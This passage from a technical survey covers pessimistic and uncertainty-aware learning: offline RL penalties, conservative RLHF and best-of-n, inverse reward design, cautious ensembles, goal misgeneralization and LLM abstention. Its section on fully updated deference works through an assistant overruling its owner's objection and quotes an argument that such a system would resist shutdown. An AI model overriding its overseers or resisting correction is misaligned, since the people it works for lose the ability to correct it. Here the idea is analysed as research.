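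Under these assumptions, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero as $T$ grows. The speed depends heavily on $n$, the number of features that describe a case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million steps, this means the agent asks about 10% of the time if cases have one feature and 72% of the time if they have ten. The measure of similarity must also capture the differences that matter. If it rates a photograph of the late grandmother as similar to any other portrait, the agent will treat the photograph as familiar.

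This result covers safety but not usefulness. In the 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when some actions are irreversible. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows a separate path, so an early disaster counts against the agent for the rest of the run. The average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both go to zero. The shortfall also shrinks slowly, roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so with $n = 10$ features, halving it takes about four million times as many steps.

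### When deference runs out

All these agents ask for help less often as they learn, which their designers count as a success. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* treats the same tendency as an obstacle to keeping AI systems under human control. A system that is unsure of its goal may let people shut it down because they know more about the goal than it does. But it may do even better by its own standards if it learns the goal from watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

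Suppose that deleting near-duplicates is worth either 6 or −4 to the owner, and the assistant knows that the owner's yes or no is wrong 5% of the time. If the assistant starts by considering both values equally likely and the owner objects, the expected value of deletion falls to −3.5, so the assistant obeys. If it starts 99% sure that deletion is worth 6, the same objection lowers its confidence only to 84%. Deletion still has an expected value of 4.4, so the assistant overrules the owner.

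Whether this is a problem depends on whether the assistant's confidence is justified. A reply in the discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that, without the technical obstacles, a system that maximised expected value in this way would be "aligned but not corrigible". It would resist being switched off, but its actions would still be good. The writer is less confident that an efficient algorithm could approximate a Bayesian agent whose candidate goals include the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Asking people questions would help it choose a colour but would not stop it making paperclips, because every goal it considers involves them.

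Cohen and Hutter's agent is partly protected against this. Its rate of deferring goes to zero, but it can remain cautious about unprecedented events, because until such an event happens, no evidence can rule out a model that predicts it will lead to disaster. If the agent has never ignored an order to stop, one of its models predicts zero reward forever after the first time it does. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would then probably never ignore such an order, however confident it was about everything else. A trained ensemble would lack this safeguard by default, because its members learn from events that have happened, and nothing in those events would lead any of them to predict disaster after the first disobeyed order.

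## Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

The agents in the last section could hand a difficult decision to a mentor, but many learners have nobody to ask and no chance to experiment. In offline reinforcement learning, a program must learn a policy solely from a fixed record of situations, the actions somebody took in them and the rewards that followed. Hospitals and makers of self-driving cars hold large records of this kind, and they have good reasons not to let a program experiment on patients or in traffic. Developers who fit a reward model to one batch of human judgements and then optimise a policy against it are in much the same position.

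### Why untested guesses favour overrated actions

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the dataset covers two options. The first has 1,000 samples with an average of 0.6. The second has a single sample of 1.0. A learner that ranks options by their averages picks the second. If it could keep trying that option, it would soon correct any overestimate, but an offline learner gets no new samples, so the error remains.

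Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious alternative. With 95% confidence, the true mean of an option with $n$ samples is at least

$$\text{average} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

This comes to about 0.56 for the first option and −0.22 for the second. The second figure is uninformative, since rewards can't fall below 0. A learner that ranks options by these lower bounds picks the first. If the second option had eight samples of 1.0, its bound would be 0.57 and the learner would pick it instead.

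*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces the problem to "spurious correlation". Even if each average is an unbiased estimate, the learner's choice depends on the errors in those averages, so it tends to pick options that were overestimated. Suppose one option has a true value of 1 and 1,000 samples, while 20 others have a true value of 0 and one sample each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the worthless options looks better than the good one. Subtracting three standard errors from every average cuts that chance to about 0.1%.

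### What the theorem guarantees

Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with $H$ steps. Their algorithm plans backwards from the last step. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows. It then subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, clips the result to the range of possible values, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its $\Gamma$. Online learners often add a similar term, rather than subtract it, to encourage exploration.

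If the error limits hold, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $V$ is expected total reward and the expectation follows the path that the best policy would take. The one-step case shows why. Let $\mu$ be an action's true value, $\hat\mu$ its estimate, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the chosen one. Then

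$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer inequalities use the error limits, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ had the highest lower estimate. The uncertainty about the chosen action drops out, leaving only the uncertainty about the best one.

The record therefore has to cover the best policy's path well, but it needn't cover anything else. Earlier theory usually required data on every situation and action, which real records rarely contain. If a fair share of the data covers the best path, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded runs, so four times as many runs halve it. The people who produced the record needn't have behaved well on the whole, as long as they took the best actions often enough for the learner to recognise them. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst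 case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

In the two-option case, the loss is at most about 0.08 if the first option is better. If the second is better, a pessimistic learner still chooses the first, and the theorem's bound of 2.4 is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

Ranking options by lower bounds amounts to worst-case aggregation over an ensemble that contains every set of true means that is plausible given the data. A handful of trained networks is only a small sample from that ensemble.

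### Conservative Q-Learning, MOPO and their successors

Real problems have too many situations for a program to count samples in each, so practical methods need a substitute for $\Gamma$. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed a popular one in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A network $Q(s,a)$ learns to predict total future reward. Its training target at one step includes its own prediction for the next, so an overestimate can spread backwards. Conservative Q-Learning adds a penalty to the training loss:

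$$\alpha\Big(E_{s}\big[\log\textstyle\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\big] - E_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Both averages run over the recorded data. The first term is a smooth version of the highest prediction in each situation, and the second is the prediction for the recorded action. Minimising the difference lowers high predictions for unrecorded actions. Suppose the network predicts 1, 1 and 5 for three actions, and the record contains only the first. The penalty is about 4.0α, and 96% of the downward pressure is on the third action. The method needs no ensemble, because it uses an action's absence from the record as the sign that its prediction may be wrong.

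*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trains an ensemble of networks to simulate the environment, and the learner then practises in the simulation. It replaces each simulated reward $\hat r(s,a)$ with $\hat r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ is the largest spread in any member's forecast. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the agreement rule because it ends a simulated run with a heavy penalty whenever the members' forecasts differ by more than a threshold.

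Later researchers kept the principle but revised the penalties. ATAC, a method from Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), replaces the fixed penalty with a search. For each candidate policy, it looks for a value function that fits the data and makes the policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) compared ATAC with Conservative Q-Learning on 15 standard datasets of simulated walking and running robots. With correct rewards, ATAC scored higher on 10 of them.

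When a language model adds a word, the new text is just the old text plus that word. Hahami and colleagues point out that this leaves no uncertainty about the environment, so the penalty has to address uncertainty about the reward instead. In 2024 and 2025, some work on language models also replaced the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which more tightly limits how much a policy can favour rare outputs.

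### Learning cautiously from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, learning it from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model is logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. The comparisons can determine a feature's weight only if the two outputs differ in that feature in at least one comparison.

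Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that a policy that follows the best-fitting weights can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds. Their pessimistic method keeps every set of weights in a confidence region around the best fit, and picks the policy whose worst reward over that region is highest. Since comparisons leave the zero arbitrary, it measures reward against a fixed reference. If $\Delta$ is the difference in features between an output and the reference, the worst case is

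$$\hat\eta^{\top}\Delta - \beta\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\Delta}$$

Here $\hat\eta$ is the best-fitting set of weights, $\beta$ is the size of the region, and the matrix $\Lambda$ measures how much the compared outputs varied along each feature. Jin and colleagues use a penalty of the same form for linear problems.

This penalty can catch an error that a small ensemble misses. Suppose the assistant that sharpens photographs and discards the originals has a record of 999 comparisons between versions that differ by one unit of sharpness, and none in which the owner lost the original. If $\Lambda$ starts at 1 for each feature, it ends at 1,000 for sharpness and 1 for lost originals. The penalty is then about 0.03β for sharpening a copy and 1.0β for sharpening and discarding the original, about 32 times as much.

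All four value models rated this action acceptable, but the confidence region also contains weights that none of them had, including some under which losing an original is very bad. Pessimism helps here only if "the owner loses the original" is one of the features, because otherwise no set of weights in the region accounts for the loss.

### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the idea after training, when a system samples answers from a base model and uses a reward model to choose among them. They measure the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ as the root mean square gap between its scores and the true rewards, averaged over the base model's answers. A second quantity, $C$, measures how much a better policy would have to favour answers that the base model seldom gives. With rewards between 0 and 1, and constant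 factors dropped, best-of-n loses at most

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

compared with that better policy. The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the second effect is real and can't be removed by a better analysis: for a large enough $n$, there are cases in which best-of-n does lose this much, up to logarithmic factors.

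Their alternative draws answers from

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\cdot\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the policy that maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence from the base model. Its loss is at most on the order of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

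This bound doesn't depend on $n$ once $n$ is large enough. With the best $\beta$, all three terms are about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and no method can guarantee a loss of smaller order.

Suppose a base model gives a good answer 10% of the time, worth 0.9, and a mediocre one, worth 0.5, almost all the rest of the time. Once in 10,000 tries it gives a worthless answer that the reward model scores at 1. All other scores are correct, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

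| Method | Chance of returning the worthless answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 0.5% | 0.89 |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| Chi-squared pessimism, β = 0.003 | 0.4% | 0.90 |

Best-of-n does nearly as well here if the operator knows to stop at about 50 samples. The advantage of pessimism is that extra computation doesn't make the results worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but did not fall under their method. The operator still has to choose $\beta$, and the ideal value depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which the operator may not know.

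The method uses only one reward model and treats an answer's rarity as a sign that its score may be wrong, so it gives little protection when the reward model overrates a common answer. If the base model produces the worthless answer 5% of the time, in place of some mediocre ones, the policy with $\beta = 0.003$ returns it every time. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.07, the value the theorem suggests for a reward model this inaccurate, still leaves a 36% chance of returning it.

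### One formula for three aggregation rules

An ensemble gives another way to estimate the uncertainty in a reward. The formula of Hahami and colleagues, introduced earlier for the photograph example, applies to any distribution $p$ of possible rewards:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

They derive the formula as the value of a game against an imaginary adversary. The adversary replaces $p$ with the distribution $Q$ that minimizes the expected reward plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $Q$ and $p$. To do this, it multiplies the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, which shifts probability towards low rewards.

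Expanding it shows where the variance penalty comes from:

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ a measure of lopsidedness. The variance penalty keeps only the first two terms. The mean and the minimum are the two extremes of the game: at very large $\beta$ the adversary can change nothing, and near zero it can put all its weight on the lowest reward.

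Suppose three value models score an action at 2, 2 and −4. The mean is 0 and the variance is 8.

| β | Adversary's weight on the −4 | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 48% | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 99.5% | −2.9 | −4 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −3.9 | −40 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation at β = 10 but overshoots at small β, as it did in the photograph example. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to infer from a few scores. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

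The formula makes the choice of rule less arbitrary, because $\beta$ represents how much the operator distrusts the ensemble. But the adversary can only reweight the rewards the ensemble's members assign, so no value of $\beta$ protects against an error that all the members share.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested whether good behavior from a pessimistic learner shows that it has learned good values. They trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the true rewards with zero everywhere, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the negatives of the true ones. Scores run from about 0 for random actions to about 100 for an expert.

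| Dataset and method | Plain imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium (ATAC) | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium-replay (ATAC) | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert (ATAC) | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| Walker, medium (Conservative Q-Learning) | 68 | 81 | 2 | 1 | 15 |

The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot meant to move forward without falling. On the first dataset, ATAC did better with negated rewards than with true ones. Recorded runs ended when the hopper fell, so the longest runs were also the most successful. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to behaviour its data don't cover, so it favours behaviour it can continue indefinitely without leaving the data, which for the hopper means staying upright and continuing to hop.

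Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the rewards it receives, whether or not they are correct, among policies that stay within the data. If all such policies happen to be good, a wrong reward does little harm. This differs from copying the recorded behaviour step by step, which can lead the learner into situations the data don't cover. The result also explains the failures. The medium-replay data contain many ways of staying upright, some much better than others, so the learner needs the reward to choose among them. Every half-cheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so a long run doesn't indicate success. Conservative Q-Learning almost always failed on the walker when the rewards were wrong, except on data from an expert.

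Two features of the experiment make the successes less surprising. First, Li and colleagues tuned each method's degree of pessimism separately for every dataset and type of reward, using scores on the true task, which someone with only wrong rewards couldn't do. Second, their decisions about what data to include and when to end a run gave the learner information about what people wanted. Before training on wrong rewards, they removed the moments of falling from the hopper and walker data, since the learner could otherwise have treated falling as familiar. That step requires knowing that falls are bad. In another set of tasks, where a robot arm had to reach a goal, they ended each recorded run at success and treated the successful state as one that could last forever. They note that data without these endings would generally lack the helpful bias.

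Caution may lead a system to copy patterns in its data without learning the values behind them. If an archivist never deleted anything, a pessimistic assistant trained on the archivist's records will probably never delete anything either, even if the owner wants duplicates removed. If the archivist routinely overwrote originals, the assistant will treat overwriting as familiar and safe. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with better rewards may not correct such a bias, because the system is still penalized for departing from the data.

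Removing bad examples helps only when the remaining data contain a good way to act. In an experiment on 16 simulated tasks with safety costs, ATAC was trained only on the recorded steps that had incurred no cost. The agents stayed within the cost limit on about half of the tasks, but on the worst task their cost was about six times the limit.

These results suggest that any test of cautious value learning should repeat the training with wrong rewards as a control. On the half-cheetah data, ATAC's score falls from 92 to 46 when the rewards are set to zero, so the true rewards mattered. On the first hopper dataset, the same change raises the score from 85 to 94, so good behaviour there is no evidence that the agent has learned what its designers wanted.

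### Errors that pessimism does not cover

The theorem of Jin and colleagues assumes that recorded rewards come from the same process that will later judge the learner. Its penalty then covers the error caused by having too few samples, which shrinks as data accumulate. More samples do not reduce a consistent error in the labels. Suppose raters consistently score the first option 0.2 too high, so that its recorded mean is 0.6 but its true mean is 0.4. With 1,000 samples, its lower bound is 0.56, well above the true mean. With 100,000 samples, the bound rises to 0.596, so the extra data make the learner more confident in the wrong value.

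More data also may not reveal that a model lacks a feature people care about, as in the example of the grandmother's photographs. If the model doesn't account for the loss of originals, a penalty for unfamiliar outputs may still prevent that loss while discarding originals is rare in the data, but the penalty stops helping once discarding them is common.

Operators can increase the penalty to allow for biased labels if they know how large the bias could be. Allowing for an overestimate of up to 0.2 lowers the first option's bound from 0.56 to 0.36, which may be enough to make a trusted default preferable. But subtracting the same amount from every option's bound leaves their ranking unchanged. To correct the ranking, operators would have to know which options the raters had overrated.

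## Experiments with agents that can act, ask for help or abstain

The offline learners in the last section stayed close to their data because their designers penalized them for leaving it. Other researchers have tested whether caution can come from uncertainty about the reward instead. In most of these experiments, an agent encounters something absent from its training without being told whether it is good or bad.

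### A hazard the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She scores these terrains and tests the robot on maps that contain no others. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and if it follows the function literally, it drives through the lava.

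Their method treats the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour on the training maps that is good by her real standards. If $\phi$ counts how much of each terrain a route crosses, and the true reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi$, then

$$P(w \mid \text{proxy}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

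Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average terrain count when the robot follows the proxy on the training maps, and $\beta$ is how reliable the robot thinks Alice is as a designer. $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of all the proxies she could have written add up to 1. No training map contains lava, so its weight affects neither $e^{\beta w\cdot\tilde\phi}$ nor $Z(w)$, and so every lava weight that was plausible beforehand stays plausible, including very negative ones. The robot samples weightings from this distribution and picks a route that does well under the worst of them.

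Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps with 5% lava. In the simpler versions, where the robot had an indicator for each terrain, it avoided lava reliably. One of these versions imitated reward hacking. Two sensors had always agreed in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. In the harder versions, the robot had 50 noisy measurements of each cell and no indicator for lava. When Alice had fitted her proxy directly to the measurements, the robot did about as well as before. It did worse when she had first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because a weighted sum of raw measurements could not easily reproduce the classifier's output.

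The same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected to solve this by having the robot ask the designer questions. They also warned that the method can't work if no weighting comes close to the true reward, which would probably happen if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values.

Two papers soon built on this one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the designer and the robot need not work from the same set of rewards. The designer can choose from a few simple ones while the robot considers more complicated ones.

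### Where to put the zero

As with reward models, each weighting's zero point is arbitrary, but worst-case planning depends on it. An engineer can shift it by accident when recoding the features. If the recoding makes one of two actions score 0 under every weighting, worst-case planning will choose the other only if it scores above 0 under all of them. This is the agreement rule, with the first action as an unintended default.

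Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three deliberate anchors. The first gives the starting position a score of 0, and a very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is. The second gives the average behaviour on the training maps a score of 0, and such a robot then tends to look for a route like the ones it took there. The third compares each route with all the other routes available under the same weighting. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the test maps being similar to the training maps. They expect the best anchor to depend on the situation.

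They also compared two ways of taking the minimum: finding the worst weighting for a whole route, or finding it separately at each step. The step-by-step method was substantially more robust. With a limited sample of weightings, it needs only one that makes lava bad, while the whole-route method needs a single weighting that rates every terrain low.

### An ensemble that learns to ask

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) replaced the designer's proxy with an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks, each trained to predict rewards. The agent trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and had eleven actions. Ten named a digit and gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which stands for asking for help, always gave 0.25, and nothing in the algorithm marked it as safe. After training, the researchers tested the agent on pictures of clothing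 or letters.

The agent's policy came from a procedure called k-of-N:

1. Draw N reward networks from the ensemble.
2. Work out how well the current policy would do under each.
3. Keep the k networks under which it would do worst.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that would have done better under those k.
5. Repeat with a fresh draw.

The agent optimises its average reward across the networks when k equals N, and comes close to planning for the worst case when k is 1 and N is large. With 1-of-20, the most cautious setting in this test, the agent roughly maximises its average reward over the worst 5% of networks. It used 100 rounds of 20 networks.

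| How often the agent asked for help | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward network | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, one policy for all images | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, a separate policy for each image | 89% | 68% |

On new images of digits, every policy was at least 96% accurate, and even the most cautious one asked for help only 2% of the time. When it was shown letters, the ones it didn't ask about were mostly those that resemble digits, such as "o" and "s".

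The gap between 29% and 89% comes from whether the agent finds the worst case for the average over all pictures or for each picture separately. The same difference in scope mattered for the robot's routes. Suppose two networks score answers to two pictures of shoes. The first network predicts a score of 1 for calling the first shoe a "3" and 0 for calling the second shoe a "7", while the second network predicts the reverse. Averaged over both pictures, these answers score 0.5 under either network, which beats the 0.25 for asking for help. Judged one picture at a time, each answer has a worst score of 0, so the agent asks for help. The right scope depends on whether a gain on one case can make up for a loss on another.

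Mohammedalamen and colleagues then made the cautious choice less obvious. With no help available, naming digit $a$ correctly earned $a+1$, and naming it wrongly lost $(a+2)/9$. Every blind guess has the same expected reward, −0.1, but a wrong "9" loses 1.22 and a wrong "0" only 0.22. When shown clothing, cautious policies chose lower digits than the others did. In another version, a signal in the input showed whether help was available. Asking earned 0.05 if it was and lost 1.22 if it wasn't. The cautious policies often asked when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and chose low digits instead.

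When the ensemble was trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, it did not learn that asking for help gave a constant reward, and lowering k no longer made the agent ask more often. With 10% of the digits, lowering k had a stronger effect than with the full dataset. An ensemble can lead an agent to a safe action only if its members already agree that the action is safe.

The last experiment used a driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed. This worked because some networks happened to extend the penalty for collisions from the ditch to the road. If none had done so, the ensemble would have given the agent no reason to slow down.

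### Trading average return against bad cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, made the degree of caution adjustable. Their agent infers a distribution over reward functions from a demonstration or starts with a prior one. It then chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{average return}) + (1-\lambda)\cdot(\text{average return over the worst } 1-\alpha \text{ of reward functions})$$

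With $\alpha = 0.95$, the second term covers the worst 5%, much as 1-of-20 does. In the photograph example, if the three value models are equally likely and the second term covers the worst third, captioning is preferred when $\lambda$ is below one third, and deleting near-duplicates is preferred when it is above.

In one test, an agent decided when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but had a small chance of being very expensive. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent never replaced anything. At $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Values in between greatly reduced the worst losses while only slightly reducing average return, which suggests that an operator can get much of the protection of $\lambda = 0$ with a higher value.

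The choice of anchor came up again in a second test. The agent watched someone cross a grid on white cells while avoiding red ones, then had to start from a corner where a shortcut ran through red cells. The costs below are invented to illustrate the result.

| | White costs 3, red 4 | White costs 1, red 10 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: one white, one red | −7 | −11 | −11 |
| Long way: four white | −12 | −4 | −12 |
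| Shortcut minus long way | 5 | −7 | −7 |

As with the failing disk, the choice depends on the anchor. The shortcut has the better worst-case total, but it could score 7 lower than the long way, which the demonstrator took. Brown and colleagues found the same split at $\lambda = 0$. The version that guarded against a low total return cut through red, while the version that guarded against doing worse than the demonstrator avoided red completely.

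The original method needs a finite list of situations and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended it to continuous situations whose dynamics the agent does not know. Brown and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety, because it covers only the uncertainty in the agent's own distribution over rewards.

### Hypotheses that disagree on purpose

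In the driving game, a useful disagreement between models arose by luck. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tried to produce such disagreements deliberately. As in the tank parable, a network can fit the training photos by recognising either the object or its surroundings. Ordinary training favours the simpler feature, so separately trained networks in an ensemble all tend to learn it.

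The DivDis method gives one network several output heads. All the heads must label the training photos correctly, but their predictions on unlabelled photos from the new setting must be close to statistically independent. Forcing the heads to give opposite answers would not work, because a head and its exact inverse rely on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the photos on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the most accurate head.

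Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photos in which, during training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Two members or heads each | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then choosing a member with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

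The middle row shows that the extra labels did not account for the difference. Neither member of the ordinary ensemble had learned to recognise the bird, so there was no good member to choose. The method did less well on a standard test with photos of celebrities, where its worst-group accuracy was 55%, against 81% for the best competing method when both could use labelled groups for tuning.

DivDis picks one hypothesis instead of giving each a veto. Vetoes would work poorly because its heads are trained to disagree. If each head independently approves half of all new cases, two heads both approve only a quarter, and ten all approve fewer than one in a thousand. Their disagreements are better suited to finding questions for a person to answer.

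Armstrong's group at Aligned AI applied the idea to an agent. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin always sits at the right end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes tests with the coin moved to random places. The agent explored 50 of the new levels without rewards, and the group's algorithm, ACE, produced two hypotheses that matched these goals. The group tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

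| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| A person picks the right hypothesis | 71.70% |

The person gave one bit of information by choosing between two pictures of a winning state. That bit helped about as much as having a second hypothesis did. Armstrong and colleagues did not test a veto. They also give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so the remaining 28% failure rate could come from lack of skill or from a wrong goal. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

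More varied training data can prevent the same failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the CoinRun test, found that agents chased the coin more reliably if it sometimes appeared elsewhere in training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But a designer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before varying it.

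Later work on deliberate disagreement has been mixed. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposed a similar method, which trains its models one after another. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that both methods depend heavily on the network's design and pretraining. Using the second-best choice of these lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and adding more hypotheses did not solve the problem. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) describe the usual training method as computationally demanding and offer one meant for larger problems. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) look for concepts that fit the training data but disagree on new inputs. *DIVERSE* avoids retraining by adding small adjustable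 layers to a trained network and searching for settings that keep its accuracy but change its behaviour. So far it has found such variants on small image datasets.

### Language models that keep answering

A language model can abstain by declining to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and an abstention scored 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if $p - (1-p)\lambda \ge 0$, or

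$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then decided for the models by applying the threshold to the confidence each had stated. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by $1+\lambda$ so that they can be compared across penalties.

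| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty and fail to act on it. The improvement in the last column supports this, but all ten models still scored below 0, the score of a program that always abstains. Their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. On these hardest questions, an external threshold corrected the failure to act on uncertainty but not the overconfidence. On a somewhat easier science test, where confidence was closer to accuracy, nine of the ten models averaged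 above 0 across all penalties with the threshold.

The ten models date from 2025, and several are small versions of larger ones, so newer models may behave differently. The questions also had factual answers, and a model's confidence about a fact differs from its confidence that a person would approve of an action. The threshold would still work in the same way. If wrongly erasing a photograph is 99 times as bad as rightly erasing one is good, the assistant should be 99% sure before it acts.

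### The payoff decides the threshold

Training can change how often a model abstains, and the scores used in training determine how confident it should be before answering. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$ and abstaining scores $a$, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above $(a+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. When wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, this threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine a common alternative in *TIAR*, which scores a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The threshold is then 50% for every question, however much harm an error would do.

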